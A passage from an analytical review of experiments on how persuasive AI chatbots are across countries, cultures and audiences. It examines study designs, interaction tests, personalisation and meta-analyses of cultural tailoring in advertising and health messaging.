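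Akbulut and colleagues do not report the age, education, region or religion of the Indian crowd workers. They also do not state the language of the Indian experiments, although they print the Indian policies, petitions and fund descriptions in English. If the conversations were also in English, the sample came from the minority of Indians who read it comfortably, and the study provides no evidence about persuasion in Hindi or Tamil.

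### What the pooled comparison can show

The comparison between countries pooled each country's participants across all three conditions, including the third who had only read cards. It therefore shows that Indian, British and American participants ended up with different rates of belief change, signing and spending, but it can't show whether the AI affected them differently. The following invented example illustrates the problem. Its percentages are the shares of participants who sign a petition, and a third of each country's participants read cards.

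| Invented example | Signed after cards | Signed after AI | AI's effect | Signed, all conditions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 27% |
| Country B | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 57% |
| Country C | 20% | 35% | 15 points | 30% |
| Country D | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 30% |

Countries A and B differ greatly in the pooled column because people in B sign more petitions regardless of the AI, which adds 10 points in each country. C and D look identical when pooled, yet the AI works in one and has no effect in the other. The pooled test would therefore show a difference between A and B but miss the difference in the AI's effect between C and D.

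The health experiments suggest that something like the first case explains at least some of the real results. About 10% to 11% of participants paid for a supplement trial in each of the three conditions, so the AI had no detectable effect on paying. Yet Indian and British participants differed more sharply on this outcome than on almost any other, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Indian participants were probably more willing to try the supplement, regardless of who or what described it. The model could in theory have raised spending in one country and lowered it in another, leaving the average unchanged, but this is much less likely.

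A similar explanation would fit the Indian pattern of more commitment with less belief strengthening. The researchers offered each participant a petition matching their final opinion, and counted a signature if that opinion also matched the side the model or the cards had argued for. Someone who agreed from the start could therefore sign without changing their mind. A population that signs and donates more freely would score high on commitment even if the AI persuaded it very little. The lower belief strengthening could partly reflect a habit of avoiding the ends of rating scales, since people have to move well towards the ends to count as strengthening their belief.

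The topics differed as well. Indian participants debated replacing farm subsidies with cash payments, a national minimum wage, and employee status for gig workers. Americans debated public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and police use of live facial recognition. Britons debated the same facial recognition question, high-speed rail, and a tax on private schools. Local topics make the experiments more realistic, but India shared no policy question with either of the other countries. A difference in results between India and Britain could therefore come from the topics rather than the culture.

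The stakes also differed between countries. The bonus that people could donate was £3 in the UK, $3 in the US and ₹180 in India. ₹180 was worth about $2 at exchange rates, though it buys more in India than $2 does in the US. £3 is also worth more than $3, which matters because the UK and the US differed on all three money outcomes but on only two of the other nine.

In the finance part of the study, the main text gives the bonus that Indians could invest as ₹180, but the printed instructions give it as ₹60. Those instructions warned Indians that they could lose "part or all" of the money, while Britons and Americans read that they could lose half. The payout figures showed a loss of half for everyone. The Indian funds also offered higher returns. The stable fund gained about 12% in a good year, compared with 8% for the British and American version.

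The health comparison is the cleanest of the three because the printed supplement descriptions and reviews have no separate national versions. India differed from both other countries on all four health outcomes, which is good evidence that the samples behaved differently when shown the same material. But the AI had the least effect in health, so these differences are weak evidence about its influence.

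### The analysis that would answer the question

The comparison that would settle this is known as an interaction test. It estimates the AI's effect against the cards in each country and then asks whether those effects differ by more than chance would explain. With odds ratios, the quantity of interest is:

ratio of odds ratios = (AI's odds ratio in India) ÷ (AI's odds ratio in the UK)

A value of 1 means that the AI shifted the odds equally in both countries. The appendices do not contain this analysis or the numbers needed for it, which are the outcome counts for each condition within each country. They list how many people showed each outcome in each condition, with the countries combined, and chart how often each outcome occurred in each country, with the conditions combined. Akbulut and colleagues have published their experimental materials and say they aim to release the data, which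 would let anyone run the test in an afternoon.

The paper reports the effect separately for each subject area. The AI's odds ratio for strengthening beliefs under explicit steering was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health, with confidence intervals that are far from overlapping. This supports the claim that a result in one subject area doesn't predict the result in another, even if stronger health cards explain part of the gap. The paper offers no comparable support for its claim about countries.

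The study may be too small to give a clear answer on some outcomes. With about 340 Indians in each policy condition, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points for the difference in the AI's effect on signing between India and the other two countries. The AI raised signing by only about 6 points across all three countries, so the test could fail to detect that the effect was absent in India. For finance, the AI increased belief strengthening by about 29 points, and the margin of error for the difference between countries is perhaps 9, so the test would probably reveal an effect half as large in India.

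Researchers would still need to choose a scale before looking at the results, because an effect can be equal on one scale and unequal on another. In the invented example, the AI adds 10 points in both A and B, but the odds ratios are 1.7 and 1.5. The control cards also need to be equally persuasive everywhere, because stronger cards make the AI look weaker. The Indian policy cards are mostly longer and more detailed than the British ones. Akbulut and colleagues raise this problem when they compare health with finance, and it applies equally to comparisons between countries.

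Jaidka and colleagues tested for an interaction between treatment and country in a study of a fact-checking chatbot. They showed people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions, and gave them a chatbot conversation, a written explanation, a list of links or no correction. With the three countries combined, the chatbot group was about a tenth of a standard deviation better than the control group at telling true from false immediately afterwards, but this advantage was gone a week later. Among 2,142 people who took part in both rounds, the change over the week did not detectably depend on the combination of treatment and country (F(6, 2130) = 0.55, p = 0.77).

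Jaidka and colleagues go too far in taking this to rule out real differences between the countries. By their own calculation, the comparisons within single countries had only a 24% to 41% chance of detecting effects of the size they observed, and detecting a difference between such effects takes even more data. Some of their other results do vary by country. All three kinds of correction made people less willing to share false claims overall, but not in the United States, where the experiment ran just before the 2024 presidential election. The team that inferred that countries do differ had not tested the AI's effect in each one.

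### Emotional and factual appeals in 22 countries

Older research on persuasion without chatbots provides a better comparison. *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*, by Ng, See and Cheung, combined 133 samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 people. In every sample, some participants had received an emotional appeal and others a factual one. The researchers calculated how much better the emotional appeal did, in standard deviations, and tested whether this difference depended on how individualistic the country was. Because both appeals went to people in the same country, a general readiness to agree cancels out, which it does not in the three-country comparison.

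The hypothesis was that emotional appeals would persuade better in collectivist societies, where people tend to experience emotions as shared, and that factual appeals would persuade better in individualist ones. In relatively collectivist countries, emotional appeals did better than factual ones by 0.19 standard deviations. In relatively individualist countries, the two were about equal, with a difference of −0.03. The pattern also appeared with a different index of individualism, and it was no weaker in recent studies than in old ones.

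If this pattern extends to chatbots, a developer that tested only for the dense factual claims that worked on Britons might overlook an emotional approach that works better in Indonesia. This is speculative, because Ng and colleagues finished searching for studies in 2023, before most of the chatbot experiments had been done.

The pattern also doesn't predict well how any particular message will perform. Individualism accounted for only about 4% of the variation between samples. Across all countries, emotional appeals were ahead by 0.11, but Ng and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.66 to 0.87. The topic and wording therefore matter much more than the country.

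Many of the samples in the review by Ng and colleagues came from the United States and other English-speaking countries, and the review included only work published in English. On its 0-to-100 individualism index, the average sample scored 76, and the "relatively collectivist" estimate is for a country scoring about 54. The review therefore has the least evidence about the countries where its theory predicts the largest effect.

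The cause is uncertain too. Collectivist countries differ from individualist ones in wealth, schooling and much else, and the analysis can't separate these factors. In experiments, briefly prompting people to think of themselves as independent made them more open to emotional appeals, the opposite of what the national pattern would suggest. Ng and colleagues respond that a passing frame of mind and a lifelong culture may not work the same way. They may be right, but their explanation then has no experimental support.

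### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

The study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues is the broadest of those that used live chatbots. In their first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries each chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They used local languages, such as Hindi in India, Arabic in Egypt and Portuguese in Brazil. The researchers had also planned a Chinese sample but could not access the model from China.

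People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot as more humanlike than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did, with an average of 3.98 compared with 3.29 on a five-point scale. As in the three-country study, average ratings could differ even if people in all these countries respond to a persuasive message in the same way.

The second experiment is more informative because it varied the chatbot within each country. In six countries, 400 people each talked to one of four versions. One had a human name and a casual style with uneven reply times, one was warm and asked friendly follow-up questions, one combined both sets of traits, and one had neither. Participants then received 100 points, exchangeable for money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled in value, and the chatbot chose how many to return,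 so sending more indicated more trust.

Across all six countries combined, the most humanlike version of the chatbot made people write more messages but did not make them send more points. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small effect on trust. Results appeared to differ by country. Brazilians reported trusting the more humanlike chatbot more and being more willing to use it again. Japanese participants reported less of both when the chatbot had the human name and casual style without the warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of humanlike design are "culturally contingent".

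Their evidence for that is thin. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but not the smaller effects usual in this field. They estimated effects separately for each country, so a significant result in Brazil and a non-significant one in Egypt don't establish that the two countries differ. They also charted 108 estimates (six outcomes for three versions in six countries). Even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance. They describe the country analyses as exploratory and not a basis for definite conclusions about any country, but they leave that caution out of their own conclusion.

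The chatbot also did not try to persuade anyone. Trust may make people easier to persuade, but the experiment did not test this, and chatting about dinner is very different from arguing about vaccination or faith. King mentions that Google DeepMind is looking for an ethical way to study manipulation in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible.

### How finely to divide an audience

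The argument against generalising also applies within countries. If we can't apply results from Leeds to Lucknow, we also can't apply results from Lucknow to Tamil-speaking Christians in Chennai, or to Muslim and Hindu families alike within Lucknow. Akbulut and colleagues needed 2,762 people to test one model on three subjects in India as a whole. No developer can repeat that for every language and faith each time it releases a model, so anyone who accepts the argument still needs a rule for deciding which groups are similar enough for results from one to apply to another.

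One possible rule is to identify traits that make people easier or harder to persuade, then test groups that differ in those traits. Trust in AI is an obvious one to consider, since Americans who trusted it more changed their beliefs more in the conspiracy experiments. Akbulut and colleagues asked all their participants about their attitudes to AI and how well they understood it, and asked those in the finance experiments about their financial knowledge, but they report no comparison of the answers by country. If Indians and Britons with similar attitudes to AI responded to the model in similar ways, a developer could recruit people with a wide range of attitudes and would have less need to test each country separately.

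Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants in their first experiment about their religion and how religious they were, but they present the results by country. Most countries had about 100 participants, which is hardly enough to compare faiths within a country. They could still check whether Muslims in Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria resemble one another more than they resemble Christians in their own countries. This would give a first indication of whether it is better to divide an audience by faith or by nationality.

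## The case that persuasion works much the same across audiences

If people everywhere responded to the same message in much the same way, a developer would not have to choose between dividing its audience by faith and dividing it by nationality. It could learn most of what it needed to know about other countries from a good test in one. Several large experiments fit this view well, although most took place in Britain and the United States.

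### Parallel persuasion

The idea comes from the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who argues that people on opposite sides of an issue respond in parallel to the same information. They move in the same direction by similar amounts, even if they still disagree afterwards. Suppose an article about the cost of prisons raises support for shorter sentences from 30 to 35 among conservatives and from 60 to 65 among liberals. Both groups have moved 5 points, and the gap between them is still 30. Theories of motivated reasoning predict instead that the conservatives will argue back against unwelcome evidence and may end up at 30 or below.

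Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, summarise the work of Coppock and others as showing that compelling political information generally persuades people, with effects that are often small but consistent and durable, as long as there are no strong cues about the sender's group. For example, the article on prisons might fail to persuade conservatives if it carried the Democratic Party's logo.

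Extending this from parties to cultures requires knowing which differences would make tailoring worthwhile. A difference in how easily two countries are persuaded isn't enough, as these invented effects show.

| Invented example | Effect of a factual message | Effect of an appeal to family honour |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 points | 6 points |
| Country B | 5 points | 1 point |
| Country C | 5 points | 8 points |

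People in A are easier to persuade than people in B, but the factual message wins in both, so a persuader gains nothing by writing a different message for B. Only C rewards a different approach. In A and B the effects follow a simple sum:

persuasive effect = strength of the message + persuadability of the audience

Where that sum holds, the best message for one audience is the best for all, and the tailoring gain over that message is zero. Supporters of the general view can therefore accept that countries differ in persuadability, as long as they deny that countries like C are common. *Microtargeting*, which means fitting messages to individuals or small groups, depends on such cases. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that earlier researchers disputed whether groups respond differently to the same message, but that most scholars accept that microtargeting works.

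The concession is a problem for anyone setting safety thresholds, because a British test could correctly identify the most persuasive message in country B and still give a wrong estimate of how much it would persuade people there. Ng and colleagues' review of emotional and factual appeals also found a weak pattern of the kind seen in C.

### What increased persuasion in Britain

The levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues provides the most evidence about what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 19 models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant to compare how much each affected persuasion.

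| Change | Added persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Later training of GPT-4o, March 2025 version against August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o in place of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| Selecting the most promising reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.59 |
| Selecting the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
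| Personalisation | 0.43 |

Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned from its initial mass of text. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change the participant's mind the most, and used it to select replies. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The benefit of scale was clearest among open models with identical post-training, where each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points. Scale had no reliable benefit among models that their developers had post-trained in different ways.

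The experiments tested personalisation fairly. In the simplest version, the model saw the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In others, the researchers used this information and nine other facts about the participant, including age, gender, ideology and party, to train the model or select its replies. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

Models told to provide information shifted opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. It is one of the closest of the eight strategies tested to deep tailoring, so its poor result supports the view that persuasion works much the same across audiences. But the models usually had to infer those values from a short conversation about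 British politics, which is a different test from writing an argument from dharma for people known to be devout Hindus.

The number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. If the amount of information causes the effect, that helps explain why personalisation adds so little, since the same statistic can persuade many different listeners. However, the link is uncertain. Across the eight strategies, the average correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

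When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Models pressed for more facts did make more errors, though. The share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to supply information.

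Even in this study, the persuasive effect was not the same for everyone. People who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. At least part of that gap exists because someone who already rates a policy at 90 can't rise by 15.

### Fitted and generic messages in the United States

Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's starting position in one of four ways. It wrote a generic message or one based on the participant's survey answers, argued directly over six turns, or conducted a six-turn "motivational interview", which encourages people to find their own reasons to change. The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order.

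All four approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points relative to the control conditions, and neither customisation nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

This may be compatible with the British finding that conversation beats a written message, because the American experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. In Britain, conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than its written message, which would add only 1.0 to 1.6 points to effects of 2.5 to 4 points. A personalisation gain of 0.43 points would have been even harder to detect. The American results therefore make a large benefit from customisation unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

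Tailoring a message to the wrong reader may affect its persuasiveness more than tailoring it to the right one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) showed Americans six social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some were generic, some suited the reader's own profile, and others suited a very different one. The 24 profiles combined age group, gender, left or right politics, and whether the person was religious. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man would see mismatched posts meant for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman. Participants could give any part of a 10-cent bonus to the charities and keep the rest.

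In the first experiment, with 658 people, matched posts raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, a matched post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, a generic post 11.1% and a mismatched post 11.0%. The gain from personalisation was statistically significant but came to about a quarter of a cent per post.

Personalisation worked better in the second experiment than in the first. Caffier and colleagues suggest this was because the human writers were addressing people like themselves, but that is doubtful, since the AI posts were the same in both experiments and the benefit of personalisation in the second did not differ detectably between AI and human posts. An effect this small may simply show up in some samples and not in others.

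The ratings of the AI posts are more informative. In the second experiment, participants rated the persuasiveness of generic posts at 4.94 on a seven-point scale, matched posts at 4.93 and mismatched posts at 4.55. Different groups responded differently to the same texts, which a strict version of parallel persuasion would not predict. But generic posts rated about as well as matched ones, so a charity could have avoided the lower ratings for mismatched posts by posting the generic version to everyone.

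### Elections in three countries

Most of this evidence comes from comparisons within one country, but the election experiments by Lin and colleagues allow a comparison between the United States, Canada and Poland. An earlier draft covered only American voters. A referee criticised its "U.S.-centric focus" in the reviews published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), and the revised version added the other two countries.

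The Polish conversations took place in Polish, and the study's supplement prints the models' sample replies in translation.

In each country, a model argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants then said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who heard the case for a candidate with people who heard the case for the rival. No group had a neutral conversation, so each figure combines a candidate's gain from one argument with any loss from the other.

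| Country | Candidate | Extra votes per 100 participants (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 (1.8–4.4) |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 (1.0–3.4) |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 (5.1–11.8) |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7–12.9) |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5–14.4) |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2–10.3) |

All six effects are positive, as the general view predicts. They vary in size, but not in line with cultural distance. Canadians share a language and much of their media with Americans, yet the Canadian effects resemble the Polish ones. The intervals are wide enough that the effects in Canada and Poland could still differ by several points.

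Persuasion could plausibly have been harder in the American election for reasons other than culture. One referee pointed out that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that Donald Trump inspires especially strong opinions. Mark Carney, by contrast, had entered electoral politics only months before the Canadian vote. A chatbot has more to tell people about a newcomer, and fewer people will have made up their minds about him.

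Another American experiment in the same paper, with 501 participants, supports this explanation. It concerned a proposal in Massachusetts to legalise some psychedelic drugs, a subject on which far fewer people have fixed loyalties. Support shifted by about 10 to 23 points on a 0 to 100 scale, depending on the subgroup, compared with about 3 points for the presidential candidates. Changing the topic within the United States made more difference than changing the country did. A developer who can fund one more experiment might learn more by testing a new topic than a new country.

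The number of candidates could also matter. Poland's first round had more than two candidates, so a supporter of the right-wing candidate Grzegorz Braun could switch to Nawrocki without crossing the main political divide. This probably doesn't explain much of the Polish result, because Lin and colleagues found similar effects when they asked about a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki alone. The experiments also took place at different times and used partly different models. Because of these differences, the experiments can't show whether culture contributed to the larger effects.

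The Polish experiment also tested personalisation. One group of 518 people talked to a model instructed not to tailor its arguments to them, and 523 talked to the standard version. The two versions had no detectable difference in their effect on vote choice, but the margin of error, by a rough calculation, is 6 or 7 points, about as large as some of the effects. The standard version also made Trzaskowski's supporters say they were more likely to vote, and this increase largely disappeared without personalisation. It disappeared just as fully in a version that kept the personal information but dropped the advice on tone and style, so personalisation may not have caused the increase.

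The measured effect of using facts also varied by candidate. Telling the model not to use them reduced its persuasive effect for Poilievre in Canada by 6.9 points, but there was no detectable reduction for Carney or for either Polish candidate. The British finding about information may therefore apply less evenly elsewhere, or these experiments may have been too small to detect the same effect.

### The same chatbot, labelled American or Chinese

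Coppock's condition about group cues allows for nationality to matter. People might discount an argument from a foreign machine that they would accept from a domestic one.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested this in *The persuasive power of large language models* with 403 American adults in April 2026. Half the topics were political (such as whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security) and half were not (such as whether social media makes people stupid). Participants read about a new model, either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI", and then debated it for three rounds. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's initial view. The researchers excluded anyone who could not remember the model's name and country afterwards, so everyone they analysed had noticed the label.

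On average, participants moved from 25.4 to 35.8 on a 0 to 100 scale where higher numbers are closer to the model's position. The label made no detectable difference to this change. Participants said beforehand that they had less trust in the Chinese model's honesty and good intentions, but they thought it just as competent. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, and the proportion was similar under both labels.

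The researchers found no difference and then tested whether they could rule one out. They could exclude a difference larger than 0.28 standard deviations, or roughly 5 points on the attitude scale. The total change was only about 10 points, so the result rules out a collapse in persuasion but not a moderate penalty for being foreign.

Liu and colleagues also stress that labelling a model as foreign does not give it a foreign style. Every participant talked to an American model, without the ways of arguing or the emphasis on particular values that a model developed in China might show. The model was always polite, and neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones. The result might have been different for a topic such as Taiwan. The researchers could not run a matching experiment in China, so the study does not show how Chinese participants would respond to a model labelled American.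 They contrast their result with earlier research in which a model became less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. For many Americans, the rival party may be a stronger group cue than a rival country.

### Personalisation is not cultural tailoring

The main objection to the general view is that nearly all the evidence for it comes from people within Western countries. Democrats and Republicans disagree about politics, but they mostly share a language, a legal system and an understanding of what a public health agency is. Finding that both move by 5 points after reading the same article doesn't show that readers in Lucknow would move by the same amount.

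The small effect of personalisation is weaker evidence about culture than it first appears, because the generic message in a British experiment already suits British readers. It is in English, refers to British institutions and relies on knowledge most British people share. For a parent in Leeds who is unsure about the HPV vaccine, a generic message might cite the National Health Service, and a personalised one might also mention her worry about side effects. Comparing the two measures the effect of adding personal detail to a message that already fits her culture. To measure the effect of cultural fit, researchers would have to show her an equally well-argued message written for a parent in Lucknow, or show the Leeds message to a parent in Lucknow.

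Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, says the British and election studies show that chatbots persuade by overwhelming people with information rather than by tailoring messages to them. That is a reasonable summary of the British results on tailoring to individual traits. But no group in either study received a message fitted to its culture, so neither can show how much cultural tailoring adds. Health researchers have measured this more directly, and others have compared religious messages with secular ones.

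The donation experiments suggest why tailoring could help more outside the United States. In the ratings, generic posts did about as well as posts matched to their readers, while posts meant for a different audience did worse. A post that seems neutral to most Americans may strike a reader in another country as meant for someone else. If so, generic posts would do worse there, and tailoring them would help by removing the mismatch.

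Models may also persuade better in some languages than others, even if people respond to information in the same way. Caffier and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage over human writers could shrink or reverse in languages and cultures with little training data. Parallel persuasion is a claim about how people respond to the same information, but a model that has less information about Nigerian politics than British politics won't give people in both countries the same information.

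This suggests an easy way to check the general view. Suppose a model makes 25 checkable claims per conversation in English and 15 in Hausa. If each claim adds about 0.30 points everywhere, as it appeared to in Britain, the model should be about 3 points less persuasive in Hausa. Researchers could count the claims and predict the effect before recruiting anyone, then run the experiment. If such predictions held in several distant locales, developers would have good reason to rely mainly on a general test, with a count of claims in each new language. A large error would show that the British result does not carry over, though it would not by itself show that culture was the cause.

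## How much a message gains from fitting its audience's culture

Advertisers and health researchers measured the gain from cultural fit long before chatbots existed. They usually compared two human-written messages, only one of which was fitted to the audience's culture. The fitted message scored a few points higher on average on a 0 to 100 scale, but it did worse often enough that a persuader could not rely on fitting to help.

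### One advertisement for Americans, another for Koreans

Han and Shavitt published the classic experiment in 1994. *Culture and Business*, a review of what cultural psychology can offer business research, reports that they first found that American advertisements tended to emphasise personal success and independence, while Korean ones emphasised harmony, family and benefits to the in-group. They then found that individualist advertisements persuaded Americans and collectivist ones persuaded Koreans.

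An experiment of this kind needs two advertisements for the same product that differ only in the value they appeal to. For chewing gum, one might promise fresh breath that makes you stand out, and the other a pack to share with your family. The researchers show each participant one of the two, chosen at random, and ask how much they like the product. The results might look like this:

| Invented example | Individualist advertisement | Collectivist advertisement | Gain from the fitted one |
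|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Korea | 66 | 70 | 4 |

Koreans rate both advertisements higher than Americans do, but that doesn't affect the result because each comparison stays within one country. A test of Koreans alone couldn't rule out that they prefer the family advertisement because it is better written. Americans prefer the other advertisement, so quality alone can't explain both results.

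One weakness of the design is that neither advertisement is neutral. Koreans might prefer the family version because it attracts them or because the individualist version puts them off. If the second reason is the whole explanation, a plain advertisement that mentioned only the taste of the gum would have done as well as the family version. Comparing a fitted message with one fitted to another culture is therefore likely to overstate how much the fitted message gains over a neutral one.

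Yan notes in a review that later experiments on health messages often did not fit the pattern. In one on cancer screening, Americans had better attitudes after an individualist appeal and Japanese participants after a collectivist one, but their intentions to get screened did not differ in the same way. Koreans showed no preference. In another experiment, on flu vaccination, Americans responded better to a message about the risk to others than to one about the risk to themselves.

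Yan suggests that appealing to people's own values can backfire when the message argues against what they already think, because they may feel it threatens their identity and argue back. For example, a poster promoting masks for "my health" might remind an individualist who dislikes them that the choice is hers. Fit can also fail when people don't notice it. MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study* reports on a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which personalised advertisements did better only because people felt the message was relevant to them.

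### The average gain in advertising

Hornikx and O'Keefe (2009) combined the advertising experiments in a meta-analysis. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, re-analysed its 67 comparisons, which involved 6,755 people. The average correlation between seeing the fitted message and being persuaded was r = 0.073, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.029 to 0.118. A correlation of 0 would mean that fit made no difference, and 1 would mean that it completely determined how people responded.

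For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts into points on a rating scale in two steps:

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

gain in points = d × standard deviation of the ratings

An r of 0.073 is equivalent to a d of 0.146, so the fitted message has an advantage of about a seventh of a standard deviation. The size of that advantage in points depends on how widely opinions are spread. The standard deviation was roughly 18 points in the debates with a model labelled American or Chinese, and roughly 31 when Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, asked Americans how warmly they felt towards transgender people. With a standard deviation of 25, a round figure between the two, the advantage is 3.7 points.

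If average support for a vaccine were 60 after an unfitted appeal, it would be about 64 after a fitted one. A randomly chosen reader of the fitted appeal would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the unfitted one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if fitting made no difference.

The effect of cultural tailoring varies widely around its average. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval, which runs from −0.223 to 0.357, or from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 19. The true effect in a new, similar study should fall within this range, whereas a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about the average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the unfitted message would be the better choice in about three in ten new studies.

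*Cultural Value Adaptation in Advertising is Effective, But Not Dependable* (2023), a meta-analysis of 25 years of advertising experiments, has since updated the 2009 work. The conclusion in its title also fairly describes the older data.

A single striking success or failure in this literature is weak evidence because the individual experiments were small. The 67 comparisons averaged about 100 participants each. With 50 people per group, the margin of error is around 10 points, nearly three times the average gain of 3.7 points. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take roughly 1,500 people. O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn that the averages may be too high if researchers left disappointing results unpublished.

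### Cultural fit compared with other choices

O'Keefe and Hoeken compared cultural tailoring with 29 other choices a persuader might make, such as telling a story or using humour. The reviews they drew on covered 1,149 studies in total. The typical choice had an average effect of about r = 0.10, and 16 of the other 29 had a larger average effect than cultural tailoring.

Including more evidence was among the most effective choices, with r = 0.225, or between 11 and 12 points by the same conversion. It was one of only two choices whose prediction interval excluded zero. This fits the British finding that chatbots that made more checkable claims were more persuasive. On these averages, a campaign choosing between researching its audience's values and finding better evidence should start with the evidence.

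The conditions that researchers have recorded so far, such as audience or topic, explain little about when a given message choice, such as fitting the audience's culture, will work. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated averages for the message choices as a whole under particular conditions, such as print messages only. With one condition specified, 97% of the prediction intervals still included both gains and losses, and with two, 99% did.

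### Which values, which countries and which authors

Janssen (2019) reports in *The effectiveness of adapting advertising appeals to cultural values* that appeals to individualism or collectivism had the clearest benefit in the 2009 meta-analysis. Researchers have also tested this dimension most. Hoeken, Starren and colleagues note in *Is it necessary to adapt advertising appeals for national audiences* that most earlier studies compared American and Asian students, which limited the values tested to these two. A weaker result for other values, such as attitudes to hierarchy or risk, may partly be due to how few experiments have tested them.

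The benefit has not appeared in Europe, even though European countries differ in how individualist they are. Janssen and Hornikx (2019), in *Adapting advertising appeals to individualism or collectivism*, showed Dutch participants material from an earlier experiment that had found very strong effects in China and the United States. Some participants wrote down their thoughts about the advertisement before rating it and others did so afterwards, in case thinking about it first would bring cultural values to mind. The adapted version was no more persuasive in either group.

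Janssen's explanation is that Europeans have both a national and a European identity, and only one can guide their thinking at a time. This is possible, but the thought-listing task was meant to bring national values to mind and had no effect. It seems at least as likely that the original result was unusually large by chance, as very strong findings from small experiments often are.

Another analysis of the advertising experiments tested whether adapted appeals work better when a researcher shares the audience's culture, by nationality or through at least ten years' residence. When at least one researcher did, adapted appeals beat unadapted ones by r = 0.081 (p = 0.016), or about 4 points. When none did, the average advantage was r = 0.041 (p = 0.128), or about 2 points.

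Outsiders' appeals were less convincing on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.357), so the data are consistent with either a real advantage for insiders or no advantage. A real advantage would be a bad sign for a language model writing about a culture it knows mainly from English text.

### Surface and deep tailoring in health messages

Nearly all the advertising experiments changed the value behind the appeal, which is deep tailoring. Health researchers have also tested surface changes. *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication* (2016) combined 58 pairs of messages seen by 30,006 people and found an average effect of r = 0.120, or about 6 points. Deep tailoring had a significantly stronger effect than surface tailoring.

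This result is some of the best support for the public health theory that deep structure decides whether a programme works. The support is indirect because the meta-analysis compares different experiments, and the teams that researched a community's values may also have written better messages in general. A direct test would give the same audience a surface version and a deep version of one message.

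Most of the health literature fails the requirement that two versions differ only in their cultural fit. Healey, Stager and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services*, searched for studies in which the adapted and standard services were otherwise identical. They started with 7,624 database records and ended with 31 studies, which were all published in the United States and had 9,831 participants in total. When they rejected a paper after reading it in full, it was usually because the two services differed in some other way.

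Of the 31 studies, 17 found at least one significant benefit from adaptation. The others found no difference or better results from the standard version. Counting any single benefit is a generous standard, because a study that measures several outcomes has several chances to find one by luck. Healey and colleagues found no type of adaptation that worked consistently and no ethnic group for whom adaptation worked better. More than half of the studies concerned African Americans, so the review is of little use for planning a campaign for, say, Hindi-speaking Muslims.

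### Matching a message to people's motives

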